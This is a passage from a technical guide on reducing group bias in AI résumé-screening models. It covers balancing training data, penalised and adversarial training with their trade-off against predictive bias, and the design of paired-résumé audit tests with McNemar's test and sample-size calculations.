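| Interview | Unaltered | 0.696 | 0.712 | 0.625 |
| Interview | Equal outcomes | 0.697 | 0.742 | 0.647 |
| Both | Unaltered | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.611 |
| Both | Equal outcomes | 0.693 | 0.747 | 0.649 |

In the most accurate model, removing the whole gap from the training data moved the Black/White ratio by 0.032 and the Hispanic/White ratio by 0.038. If the model advances 60% of White applicants, the change in the Black/White ratio means that it advances 448 of every thousand Black applicants instead of 429. It would have to advance 480 to reach a ratio of 0.8.

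Even reversing the gap in the training data was not enough. At a training ratio of 1.4, 84% of Black and Hispanic applicants in the data were successful, compared with 60% of White applicants. The best model's ratio for all non-White applicants combined rose by 0.100, from 0.688 to about 0.79, and its accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. Reaching that training ratio by copying alone requires each successful Hispanic applicant to appear about nine times in the training data.

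Equalizing headcounts typically raised the ratios by about 0.01. This small effect fits the researchers' observation that the relation between test results and job performance rarely differs between groups, so equalizing headcounts has little to correct. But adding successful Black and Hispanic applicants had already enlarged those groups, so the experiment may understate the effect of equalizing headcounts alone. Synthetic records did about as well as copies, raising the ratios slightly for models that used the questionnaire and lowering them slightly for the others.

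Balancing had a larger effect when the models selected only a tenth of applicants. For questionnaire models, the average Black/White ratio rose from 0.56 with unaltered data to 0.62 with equal outcomes and 0.81 with a training ratio of 1.4. For interview models, equal outcomes raised the average Black/White ratio from 0.75 to 0.82 but left the Hispanic/White ratio at 0.69.

An impact ratio from a sample of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so a change of 0.032 in one model would be weak evidence of an effect. The trend is believable because it recurs across thousands of models tested on the same applicants. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because accuracy here means agreement with the employer's past decisions, which may be biased. Hickman and colleagues had no data on how people performed on the job, so the experiment can't show whether the balanced models chose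 better or worse employees.

### Why the effect is small

Suppose an employer has 50 interview slots and gives them to the 50 applicants with the highest scores. Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change who gets an interview. Balancing the training data does so only if it changes how the applicants rank against each other.

With a single feature it can't do that. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers and a model sees only a test score, on which women average half a standard deviation lower, as in the earlier example of cut-offs. Before balancing, the model might compute −0.5 + 0.8 × test score, and afterwards 0.1 + 0.6 × test score. Either way, a higher test score gives a higher rank. Any increasing formula selects the same people:

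| Share selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0.67 |
| A tenth | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.41 |

Reweighing, copying and SMOTE cannot change these ratios unless they reverse the formula's ranking of applicants, but changing the number of people selected can. If the employer selects 42% of applicants, the ratio is 0.63. A developer who lets that share drift to 50% after balancing will see an apparent improvement of 0.04, even though the ranking has not changed.

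When a model uses several features, balancing can help by changing their relative weights. Suppose the model combines the test with a work sample that men and women do equally well on, that is independent of the test, and that predicts performance just as well. If the model weights the two equally, the gap in the combined score is 0.35 standard deviations and the impact ratio is 0.75 when half are selected. If it gives the work sample twice the weight of the test, the impact ratio rises to 0.84, but the score's correlation with performance falls by about 5%. Hickman and colleagues measured the same kind of trade-off.

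Balancing works best on a feature that predicts the target only because it reveals the group. In the earlier example of the word "women's", recruiters had advanced 20% of 900 men and 10% of 100 women, and women with the word did no worse than other women. Reweighing gives both groups a success rate of 19%. Résumés with and without the word then also succeed 19% of the time, so the word's weight falls to zero. But a feature that separates strong from weak applicants within each group keeps most of its weight, so any gap between the groups on that feature keeps most of its effect on the scores.

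Reweighing multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for everyone in a group. In the running example, that factor is 1.69 for women (1.40 / 0.83) and 0.72 for men (0.84 / 1.16). It doesn't change how applicants compare with others of their own sex. A model that is given each applicant's sex can apply these factors directly, so a woman's predicted chance of success rises from 40% to 53% while a man's falls from 50% to 42%, and she overtakes him. A model that has only weak proxies for sex can't reverse their order this way. Hickman and colleagues think that giving a selection model applicants' demographic data is probably illegal in the United States, but they expect the law to allow balancing the training data before the model is in use.

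Balancing probably looks more effective on census data than on real applicants because the models trained on census data could use sex as an input. Assafuah, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Framework for Bias Detection and Mitigation in AI-Driven Recruitment Systems*, used the same kind of census records as Kamiran and Calders, with high income standing in for being hired. Women's impact ratio was initially about 0.19 to 0.20. Reweighing alone raised it to 0.73 for logistic regression, 0.65 for a neural network and 0.45 for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), while accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. These gains are large, but all three models still fell short of 0.8. The researchers write that they withheld sex, race and age from the models. Yet their analysis ranks gender as the most influential feature in the logistic regression,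 which could happen only if the model they analysed took gender as an input.

When reweighing was combined with SMOTE, the ratios reached only 0.41, 0.41 and 0.32. The procedure calculates the weights before resampling, so the weights may no longer have matched the records. A developer who combines methods should recalculate the group rates after the last step.

Research on rare outcomes supports the ranking argument. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE did better than no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that depends on the cut-off. On ROC-AUC, the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, it did better in 49.7% of comparisons, about what chance would give. With strong models, moving the cut-off worked better than SMOTE. These tests balanced outcomes rather than demographic groups, so they bear only indirectly on hiring, but they show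 that balancing can easily shift the scores without changing the ranking.

### When balancing helps and when it does harm

Balancing has the strongest justification when the recorded outcomes are biased against a group. Even then, the choice of method matters. In the earlier example of 500 men and 500 women, 200 of each could do the job, and recruiters advanced all the capable men but only 120 of the capable women. Suppose that a preliminary model can tell capable applicants from the rest. Each method equalises the overall success rates at 32%, but they treat the capable applicants differently:

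| Training data | Success rate of capable women | Success rate of capable men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 60% | 100% |
| Reweighing | 69% | 100% |
| Preferential sampling | 80% | 100% |
| Relabelling | 80% | 80% |

Reweighing helps least because it reduces the weight of every rejected woman equally, although the recruiters were wrong about only 80 of the 380. A model that can infer sex will still rank capable women below capable men, and an employer with 200 places could fill them all with men. Preferential sampling focuses on the women the recruiters most likely misjudged. Relabelling treats capable men and women alike, but only by recording 40 capable men as failures. Both of these methods depend on the preliminary model, which is trained on the same biased decisions and may not identify the capable women.

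*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) gives another reason to favor borderline cases when resampling. It compares how much rejected people in different groups would have to change to be approved for credit. Reweighing widened the average gap between groups from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and random resampling widened it to 0.0125, even though both made predictions fairer. Preferential sampling brought the two kinds of fairness closer together.

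Balancing can do harm if the recorded outcomes are accurate. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (*Reweighting is not Harmless*, 2026) ran 3,000 rounds of simulations in which they knew everyone's true outcome. Group A was either a fifth or half of the population, and its true success rate was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, compared with 10% for group B. Where the rates differed, reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between the groups, for example from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points.

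Reweighing didn't remove the gap between otherwise identical people, even though the models had each person's group as an input. In the simulations, belonging to the better-placed group doubled a person's odds of success. But the groups' overall success rates, 10% and 7%, differ by a factor of only about 1.5 in odds, because many people were almost certain to succeed or fail whatever their group. Reweighing corrects for the gap in overall rates, so it cancelled the factor of 1.5 and left a factor of about 1.4.

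Reweighing also affected small groups most. The overall success rate is always closer to the larger group's rate, so reweighing has to move the smaller group's rate further to match it. When group A was a fifth of the population and had the higher success rate, the model missed 36.8% of its truly successful members after reweighing, up from 30.7%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap in predictions would have seen an improvement with no drawback.

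The same could happen to women in a male-dominated occupation if the few who apply are unusually well qualified. Suppose 30% of 100 women and 20% of 900 men succeed, and the decisions are fair. Reweighing gives each successful woman a weight of 0.70 and each successful man 1.05, so the model learns to undervalue the women. Before removing a gap, a developer should therefore check which group it favors and whether there is evidence that bias caused it. After balancing, the developer should compare both the selection rates and the share of good applicants rejected in each group.

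After balancing, the scores can also no longer be read as probabilities. Where the records were accurate, the woman with a true 40% chance now has a score of 53%, and the man with a true 50% chance has 42%. Balancing has therefore introduced predictive bias. This matters most to employers who treat a score as the chance that an applicant will do well, for instance by advancing everyone who scores at least 50%.

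### Experiments with résumés and language models

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, census tables and simulations. Few experiments train language models on balanced résumés, and the closest recent work changes something other than the balance of the training data.

*ConFit v2* (2025) describes a system that learns to match résumés with jobs from past acceptances and rejections. Men had written 72% of the résumés in its training data. The researchers normally removed gender information, but as a test they put it back for the roughly 15% of résumés whose owners had volunteered it. The gap between men and women in the system's rankings widened by about 10%, but by only about 6% in a version trained on harder counterexamples, which were résumés that looked like a good match but were not the right one. The researchers explain that the model could not tell such close cases apart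 by gender, so it had to learn more relevant differences. This suggests that developers may benefit from choosing more informative comparisons as well as from equalising counts, though this was a single case study and the researchers did not rebalance the data by gender.

Fine-tuning can also target the text that applicants read. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, fine-tuned a language model to find and correct biased wording in job descriptions, because that wording was influencing a hiring platform's recommendations. Their method, AutoRefine, rewards the model when its edits improve measured results later in the system, rather than using balanced examples. They tested it on a public hiring dataset and a real hiring platform. The method doesn't change the résumés or the records of past decisions.

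## Constraining the model during training when balanced data is not enough

Balancing the training data leaves most of a gap between groups in place when the gap comes from features that help predict the target, as in the experiment on 2,501 applicants. A developer who needs to reduce the gap further can constrain the training by deleting features that widen it, penalising the model for group differences, or using adversarial training. These methods use people's group membership during training, but the finished model scores applicants without it.

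### The diversity–validity trade-off

The measures that best predict job performance, such as cognitive ability tests, often show the largest group differences. Psychologists call this the diversity–validity trade-off. They traditionally managed it by adjusting the weights of a few tests, as in the earlier example of giving a work sample more weight than a test on which women scored lower.

Pareto-optimization makes this search systematic. The developer calculates validity and the impact ratio for many sets of weights, and discards a set if another does better on one measure and at least as well on the other. The employer then chooses among the sets that remain. *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off* (Rupp, Song and Strah, 2020) traces the history of such methods and gives practical guidance on Pareto-optimization. Choosing weights this way is manageable with five test scores,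 but a recorded interview can yield thousands of features, so the developer has to automate the work.

### Removing predictors

Rottman and colleagues, who all worked for the vendor HireVue, tested two automated methods on video interviews with 32,989 people who applied to teach at one US organisation. Each applicant answered four questions, in about 1,700 words on average. Software transcribed the answers and turned them into 16,285 features. Of these, 15,517 recorded whether the applicant used a particular word, and a language model produced the other 768. The target was a rating of teaching quality, available for the 13,518 applicants the organisation hired.

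The researchers trained a linear model on 70% of the applicants and tested it on the rest. Its scores had a correlation of 0.556 with the ratings, but White applicants scored 0.617 standard deviations higher than Black applicants. The gap in the ratings was 0.444 standard deviations. The model's gap is wider partly because its scores vary less than the ratings, so the same difference in rating points equals more standard deviations.

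Their first method deletes features that add a lot to the gap relative to their effect on the scores. For each feature it computes

ratio = w(x̄ₕ − x̄ₗ) / (|w| × SD)

where w is the feature's weight, x̄ₕ and x̄ₗ are its averages in the higher- and lower-scoring groups, and SD is its standard deviation. Suppose 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants use the word "curriculum", and the word raises scores. The standard deviation of such a yes-or-no feature is about 0.5, so the ratio is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30. A word that 52% and 50% of them use gets 0.04. With several pairs of groups, the method adds up the ratios and gives more influence to the pairs with the largest gaps in scores. The researchers deleted the 100 features with the highest totals, retrained the model and repeated this 40 times.

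The method is meant to delete features that contribute little validity, but the size of a feature's weight cancels out of the formula. In a linear model, the method therefore ranks features by how much the groups differ on them, regardless of how useful they are, and can delete strong predictors. Deleting 4,000 features cut the gap between Black and White applicants to 0.073, but validity fell to 0.418. The deletion also reversed the small gap between women and men.

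### Penalising group differences

The other method keeps every feature and changes the objective. Training now looks for the weights that minimise

cost = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σwⱼ² + β Σ(mₖ − m)²

The first term is the usual prediction error, where yᵢ is a person's recorded rating and ŷᵢ is the model's score. The second discourages large weights so that the model doesn't memorise its training data. The third penalises differences between groups, where mₖ is the average score of group k and m is the average for everyone. The developer sets β, and a higher value penalises these differences more heavily.

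Suppose three quarters of applicants are White and average 2.4, while the rest are Black and average 2.0. The overall average is 2.3, so the sum in the penalty is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. Halving the gap would reduce the sum by three quarters, to 0.025. The penalty therefore gives the model little incentive to shrink a gap that is already small.

Rottman and colleagues penalised gaps by ethnicity, sex and age at the same time. The last column of this table converts the gap into an impact ratio, assuming bell curves of equal width and a cut-off that half of White applicants pass:

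| Model | Validity | Black–White gap | Gap by age (under 40 and older) | Black/White impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.516 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 features deleted | 0.509 | 0.343 | 0.327 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 features deleted | 0.418 | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.412 | 0.301 | 0.68 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.521 | 0.240 | 0.168 | 0.81 |
| Penalty, β = 10 | 0.488 | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.94 |

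The penalty was clearly better than deletion, losing half as much validity to bring the gap down to about 0.07. A penalty can shrink a feature's weight slightly, whereas deletion removes the feature entirely, and the model can still reproduce the gap through the remaining features. Removing the first third of the gap lowered validity only from 0.556 to 0.543, a difference within the range of chance.

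A penalty on average scores doesn't guarantee the selection rates at a particular cut-off. With β = 1, the ratio is 0.81 when half of White applicants pass, but only 0.64 when a tenth of them do. A developer should therefore choose β for the cut-off the employer will use.

The sample is large, but HireVue has a commercial interest in the result, and the organisation never used the models to hire anyone. The models predicted a single rating of perceived quality. HireVue's software classified each applicant's demographic group from their name and a still from the video, with a reported accuracy of 87% for ethnicity. Rottman and colleagues think classification errors probably made the original gaps look smaller and the methods look less effective.

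### Adversarial training

A penalty on averages works on the model's final scores. Adversarial training is usually more ambitious and tries to remove information about the group from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that it computes on the way to a score. The main network turns a résumé into this representation and then into a score. A second network, the adversary, receives the representation and predicts the applicant's sex. The two networks have opposed losses:

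adversary: minimise L(sex)

main network: minimise L(score) − λ L(sex)

L(sex) is the adversary's prediction error and L(score) is the main network's. Because of the minus sign, the main network's objective improves when the adversary's error rises. Suppose a small change to the main network would lower the scoring error by 0.05 and the adversary's error by 0.30. If λ is 0.1, the change improves the objective by 0.02, so training makes it. If λ is 0.5, the change worsens the objective by 0.10, so training moves the network the other way. Software often implements this with a gradient reversal layer, which passes the representation to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the correction that comes back.

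Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, tested the idea on FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic résumés. Each combines a short biography with ratings of education, experience and similar qualifications. Because the résumés are synthetic, they come with fair scores based on qualifications and job sector as well as biased ones that reflect applicants' sex. The researchers trained models on the biased scores, then used the fair scores to check how many of the best candidates reached a shortlist of 500. They compared adversarial training with a method that finds the words with most influence on the scores, masks those that reveal sex and retrains the model. These are the results with BERT, a language model that converted the biographies into numbers:

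| Training | Impact ratio | Best men shortlisted | Best women shortlisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair scores | 0.95 | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Biased scores | 0.44 | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 0.97 | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 0.85 | 86.4% | 79.6% |

The model trained on biased scores had no field for sex and inferred it from the biographies. With either remedy, masking or adversarial training, the impact ratio rose above 0.8 and the model found more of the best candidates overall. Masking equalised the shortlist more fully, but the words that differed by sex included "psychology" for women and "engineering" for men. Masking such words can also hide qualifications, which may be why this model found fewer of the best candidates than the adversarial one. Adversarial training did not remove all the information about sex. When the researchers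 plotted the model's representations, men and women still formed separate clusters within each job sector. The adversarial model also found more of the best candidates than the model trained on fair scores, which is odd, so that result needs replicating before a developer relies on it.

Can adversarial training replace cleaning the text? Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared the two on the same synthetic résumés with nine embedding models. The cleaned biographies had no names, pronouns or titles. The figures below are medians across the nine models for a shortlist of 100:

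| Biographies | Adversarial training | Impact ratio | Best candidates shortlisted | Gap between men and women in that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | No | 0.28 | 66% | 53 points |
| Original | Yes | 0.56 | 77% | 31 points |
| Cleaned | No | 0.72 | 73% | 15 points |
| Cleaned | Yes | 0.75 | 79% | 17 points |

Adversarial training helped every model on the original text, but cleaning the text improved equality more. This was true even though the researchers had let models on the original text stray further from the biased targets to improve fairness. On cleaned text, adversarial training helped models find more of the best candidates but had mixed effects on equality. Only two of the nine models reached an impact ratio of 0.8 with cleaning alone, and only two did with both methods. The ratios are lower than in Peña and colleagues' study partly because the shortlist was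 shorter, which magnifies any remaining gap.

Cleaning is not enough because ordinary words can still reveal a person's sex. A classifier could identify sex from the cleaned biographies and the other résumé data 75–80% of the time, compared with 97% or more before cleaning. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports similar leakage in German résumés written by language models. After anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, a classifier still identified gender with 83% accuracy in ChatGPT's résumés and 88% in Gemini's, using cues from a small set of neutral-looking words. Ethnicity was much harder to identify.

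These experiments favour adversarial training in one respect. In FairCVdb, men and women are equally qualified, so hiding sex removes little that a fair model would need. If men in a real pool have more years of experience, a network that has to hide sex must also blur experience. A developer should also train a fresh classifier on the finished representation, because the network may have learned to defeat only the adversary it trained with. (Developers can also edit a finished language model's internal activations, which requires no such training.)

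### Why a constrained model shows predictive bias

*Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a model constrained to limit adverse impact will almost always show predictive bias, unless the unconstrained model already meets the limit. Better data or a better algorithm can't remove this problem. Predictive bias is a serious objection in employment testing, where professional standards treat unequal selection rates as a reason to look for bias but not as bias in themselves.

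Suppose an employer can select a fixed number of applicants. With no constraint, it does best by taking those with the highest expected performance, given their features x. Now the employer also requires a minimum impact ratio. If the original selection falls short, each additional minority applicant has some extra value because they help meet the requirement. Call this value λ. The model may not see anyone's group, so it can award only λ times the probability that the applicant belongs to the minority. The best possible score is therefore

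score(x) = E(Y | x) + λ · Pr(minority | x)

where E(Y | x) is expected performance. The second term is on average larger for minority applicants, unless the features reveal nothing about group membership. When two applicants have the same score, more of the minority applicant's score will tend to come from this bonus and less from expected performance. That is predictive bias, and it arises even if every feature is free of it. There is no such effect if λ is zero or everyone gets the same bonus, but in those cases the constraint has not changed the ranking at all.

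The bonus depends on how much an applicant resembles the minority, so it can also harm members of the group it should help. Suppose λ is 20 and two Black applicants have these scores:

| | Expected performance | Estimated chance of being Black | Bonus | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant A | 70 | 80% | 16 | 86 |
| Applicant B | 78 | 20% | 4 | 82 |

If the cut-off is 84, the model selects A and rejects B, who is better qualified. It rejects B because her record looks like those of white applicants. A model that used race as an input would give both Black applicants the same bonus and keep B ahead, but US law generally forbids selection models to use race.

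Highly qualified applicants are especially at risk of being passed over. Suppose two equally large groups have average test scores half a standard deviation apart. A person who scores midway between the averages has a 50% chance of belonging to the lower-scoring group, while someone two standard deviations above that midpoint has only a 27% chance. A bonus based on this probability therefore shrinks as scores rise. If the test is the only feature, the model can improve the impact ratio only by rejecting some people with higher scores and selecting others with lower ones.

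*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) reports that training under fairness constraints introduced discrimination that was absent from the data. The data were simulated hiring decisions based only on experience, and women had less experience on average and longer hair. Hair length is useless for predicting performance, but it becomes useful to a model that has to equalise results without data on anyone's sex. When the constraints covered both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances, the model met them by rejecting everyone.

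Zhang and colleagues checked their proof with 4,320 simulation runs. They generated applicants with five measures, including cognitive ability and a structured interview, and varied the algorithm, the amount of training data, the share selected, the size of the group differences and the required impact ratio. They found statistically significant predictive bias in 89.6% of runs. The average effect was modest, since adding race to the model's score explained another 2.6% of the variation in performance. The bias was greatest when the model selected only a tenth of applicants and had to equalise selection rates completely. The choice of algorithm and the amount of training data made little difference.

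In one set of simulations, raising the required impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered validity from 0.48 to 0.37. At ratios of 0.7 or more, the constrained model rejected over 20% of the minority applicants whom the unconstrained model would have selected. Minority applicants still gained as a group, because moving from 0.3 to 0.7 roughly doubles the number selected.

The researchers also found predictive bias, though less of it, in real test results for entry-level jobs at a Fortune 500 company, where average performance differed by only 0.11 standard deviations between the groups. HireVue's data show predictive bias too. In the unconstrained model, a formula that fitted White teachers overestimated Black teachers' ratings by 0.13 standard deviations. With β = 10, the overestimate rose to 0.41, close to the whole gap between the two groups' ratings.

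Zhang and colleagues see nonlinear models as the main danger and say that a linear model is safe if every feature is free of predictive bias. HireVue's model was linear, but its features were thousands of separate words, which are unlikely to all be free of predictive bias. The example of the test and the work sample shows the risk, because doubling the weight of the work sample undervalues the test. The test still predicts performance, so women with the same combined score as men will perform slightly worse on average.

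Part of the problem may come from asking the model to make the final decision. Xu and Zhang point out in *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that employers mostly use models to decide whom to interview. Suppose one applicant is certain to perform at 60, while another has an even chance of 90 or 20. The first has the higher expected performance (60 against 55), but the second is worth an interview if the interviewer can spot and reject a poor candidate. Xu and Zhang argue that a model designed for screening should take more such risks, and that this reduces the unfairness within the minority group. The benefit depends on interviewers being able to tell strong candidates from weak ones.

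### When the performance records are biased

Researchers measure predictive bias against recorded performance, so the objection weakens if the records are unfair. For example, if supervisors underrate Black employees by 0.4 standard deviations, a model that gives equally good Black and White applicants the same score will appear to overestimate the Black applicants by 0.4. Rottman and colleagues argue that the rise in predictive bias in their own results is desirable if the gap in ratings comes from biased measurement. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of methods for reducing bias, cites evidence that race, gender, attractiveness and accent can distort assessors' ratings.

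The FairCVdb experiments support this reply. Their targets were biased by design, and suppressing information about sex helped the models find more of the truly best candidates. Real employers, however, have no fair scores to compare with. And since prejudice may explain only part of a gap in ratings, the reply may justify removing only that part of the gap.

The reply also doesn't fully answer Applicant B's complaint. If supervisors underrate all Black employees equally, a fair correction would raise A and B by the same amount, but the constrained model still gives B a quarter of A's bonus. That would be right only if supervisors were harsher on people who fit their group's stereotype, for example because of an accent.

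### Choosing between balancing and constraining

| | Balancing | Constraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer needs | Training records and software that accepts weights or copies | Control of the training procedure as well |
| Control over the gap | Indirect, and often weak | Direct, through β or λ |
| Best use | Removing a proxy that predicts the target only because it reveals the group | Reducing a gap that comes from many useful features |
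| Main risk | The ranking barely changes | Well-qualified people lose out because they resemble another group |

Balancing the data is the simpler first step. If the impact ratio is still too low at the employer's real cut-off, adding a penalty is usually a better next step than deleting features, because the developer can increase the penalty's weight, β, gradually and plot validity against the gap. Adversarial training suits text, but the developer should clean the text first.

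Evidence that the ratings used as the training target are biased justifies a stronger constraint, but developers should be more cautious if the gap also appears in reliable measures of output. At each setting of β, the developer should list the minority applicants whom the unconstrained model would advance and the constrained one would reject. If that list contains many strong candidates, adding a valid measure with a smaller group difference may be better than raising β further.

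## Designing and scoring an adversarial test

A developer who has balanced the data or constrained the training still needs to check whether the finished model reacts to a name or a club on a résumé. The usual method is a paired-résumé test, which researchers developed to study human employers. British studies were using it by 1970.

### Field experiments on employers

In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with one of each pair under a distinctively Black name and the other under a distinctively white name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A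 white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications with randomly assigned names to 108 large companies. White names had a contact rate of about 25%, and Black names lowered it by 2.1 percentage points. The impact ratio was 0.92, so these employers as a group would still have passed the four-fifths rule. Men and women had nearly equal contact rates on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so a tester who pools all jobs can miss this kind of discrimination.

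Models are easier to test than employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the field researchers sent different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A model that handles each request separately has no record of the earlier one, so a tester can submit the same résumé under both names.

### Choosing the cues

The tester first chooses which characteristics to test and how to signal each one. Names are the most common cue for race and sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names that were much more common in one racial group's birth records than in the other's, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as distinctively Black names, although the records showed that they were.

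Each group needs many names, because any single name also hints at age or social class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each combination of race and sex, and gives men and women of the same race the same surname.

It also helps to check that the model recognises which group a cue is meant to signal. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, pronouns and a line about affiliations to résumés, then asked four language models to identify the applicant's group. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American ones. If a test with those cues found no bias against Native Americans, the models might not have recognised the cues.

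Some cues also carry information about the applicant's abilities. Membership of an LGBTQ club reveals something about sexual orientation, but membership of any club may suggest that a person is sociable. Kline and colleagues therefore gave some applicants an LGBTQ club and others a political or academic club. Likewise, if a résumé lists a scholarship for disabled students, its twin should list an equally prestigious scholarship rather than leave the line blank. If the cue is a historically Black university, the twin should list a university of similar standing.

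A career gap is harder to use as a cue, because adding a gap to only one résumé measures how much the model penalises gaps, not how it reacts to sex. The tester can instead put the same gap in both résumés and explain it as "travel" in one and "maternity leave" in the other.

### Writing the résumés

The base résumés should include qualified, borderline and unqualified applicants. Suppose a model advances everyone who scores 60 or more and deducts three points for a female name. If every base résumé scores about 90, the penalty never changes a decision, because it affects the outcome only for résumés that would otherwise score from 60 to just under 63. Unqualified applicants help find the opposite fault, a bonus that advances members of one group who can't do the job.

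In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) describe how to build such a set. For each of 14 jobs, they started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Experts reviewed the results, with an average agreement of 81%. Testers can also use such a set to check whether the model responds to qualifications at all. This check matters because Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many language models could not consistently select the better-qualified candidate.

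The tester should record scores as well as decisions. When Roy and colleagues removed three required skills from a software engineer's résumé, the average score one model gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still advanced every version when they asked for a yes or no. A name-swap test on those yes-or-no answers would have found no difference between names, even if names had a large effect on the scores.

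The tester then makes the twin résumés, ideally with a program that replaces the cue and changes nothing else. Changing one cue at a time shows which one matters. Keita and colleagues at first changed names, honorifics, pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic" together, and found that models estimated higher salaries for the male versions. They then separated the cues. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Changing several cues together is still a useful extra test, because real résumés contain many weak cues that may add up.

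### Running the test

The test should use the employer's own prompt, job description and cut-off. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, the cut-off that best matched a model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100 across models. If the employer ranks applicants, the tester should place each twin in turn among the same other applicants and see whether it reaches the shortlist.

Language models can give different answers to the same request, even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Roy and colleagues therefore ran each request 20 times. Repeated runs of identical résumés also show how often decisions differ when the name stays the same. If 2% of identical pairs get different decisions but 5% of name-swapped pairs do, the names are affecting decisions, even if each group is favoured equally often.

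When a prompt contains several résumés, the tester should also reverse their order. All four models in Roy and colleagues' study picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found a small advantage for the candidate listed first. Since the direction of the effect varies, no standard correction will work for every model.

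Before seeing any results, the tester should decide how large a gap the model may have and still pass. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to choose a limit that the model already meets. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting data. They also planted disparities in some rankings to see whether their method could find them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. A tester can do the same by deducting a few points from one group's scores and checking that the test detects the difference.

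### Counting the discordant pairs

Suppose a tester runs 4,000 pairs, each with one male and one female name, and gets these decisions:

| | Female twin advanced | Female twin rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male twin advanced | 1,400 | 130 |
| Male twin rejected | 80 | 2,390 |

The model makes the same decision for both twins in 3,790 of the 4,000 pairs. The other 210 are discordant pairs, in which it advances one résumé and rejects its twin. It advances the man in 130 discordant pairs and the woman in 80, so the gap is (130 − 80) / 4,000, or 1.25 percentage points.

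If the name had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either twin, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs favouring each group, and subtracting 1 corrects for their being whole numbers. The result is (|130 − 80| − 1)² / 210 = 11.4. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce a value this high less than once in a thousand tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.5 to 2.0 points.

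The women's impact ratio in this example is 1,480 / 1,530, or 0.97, so the model would easily pass the four-fifths rule despite this result.

Bertrand and Mullainathan made a similar comparison by employer. White applicants did better in 111 of the job advertisements and Black applicants in 46. Treating each advertisement as a pair gives a McNemar statistic of 26.1.

### How many pairs a test needs

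The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, d, and the share of pairs that are discordant, q. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the tester needs approximately

n = 7.85 × q / d²

With 5% discordant pairs and a gap of one percentage point, this is 7.85 × 0.05 / 0.01², or about 3,900 pairs. Halving the gap multiplies the number by four:

| Discordant pairs | 0.5-point gap | 1-point gap | 2-point gap |
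| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 6,300 | 1,600 | 390 |
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |
| 10% | 31,400 | 7,800 | 2,000 |

A short pilot run will show which row applies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs each, and the share of discordant pairs ranged from about 2% to 15%.

A paired test needs far fewer résumés. With unrelated résumés for men and women and selection rates of about 38%, detecting a one-percentage-point gap would take roughly 37,000 résumés per group.

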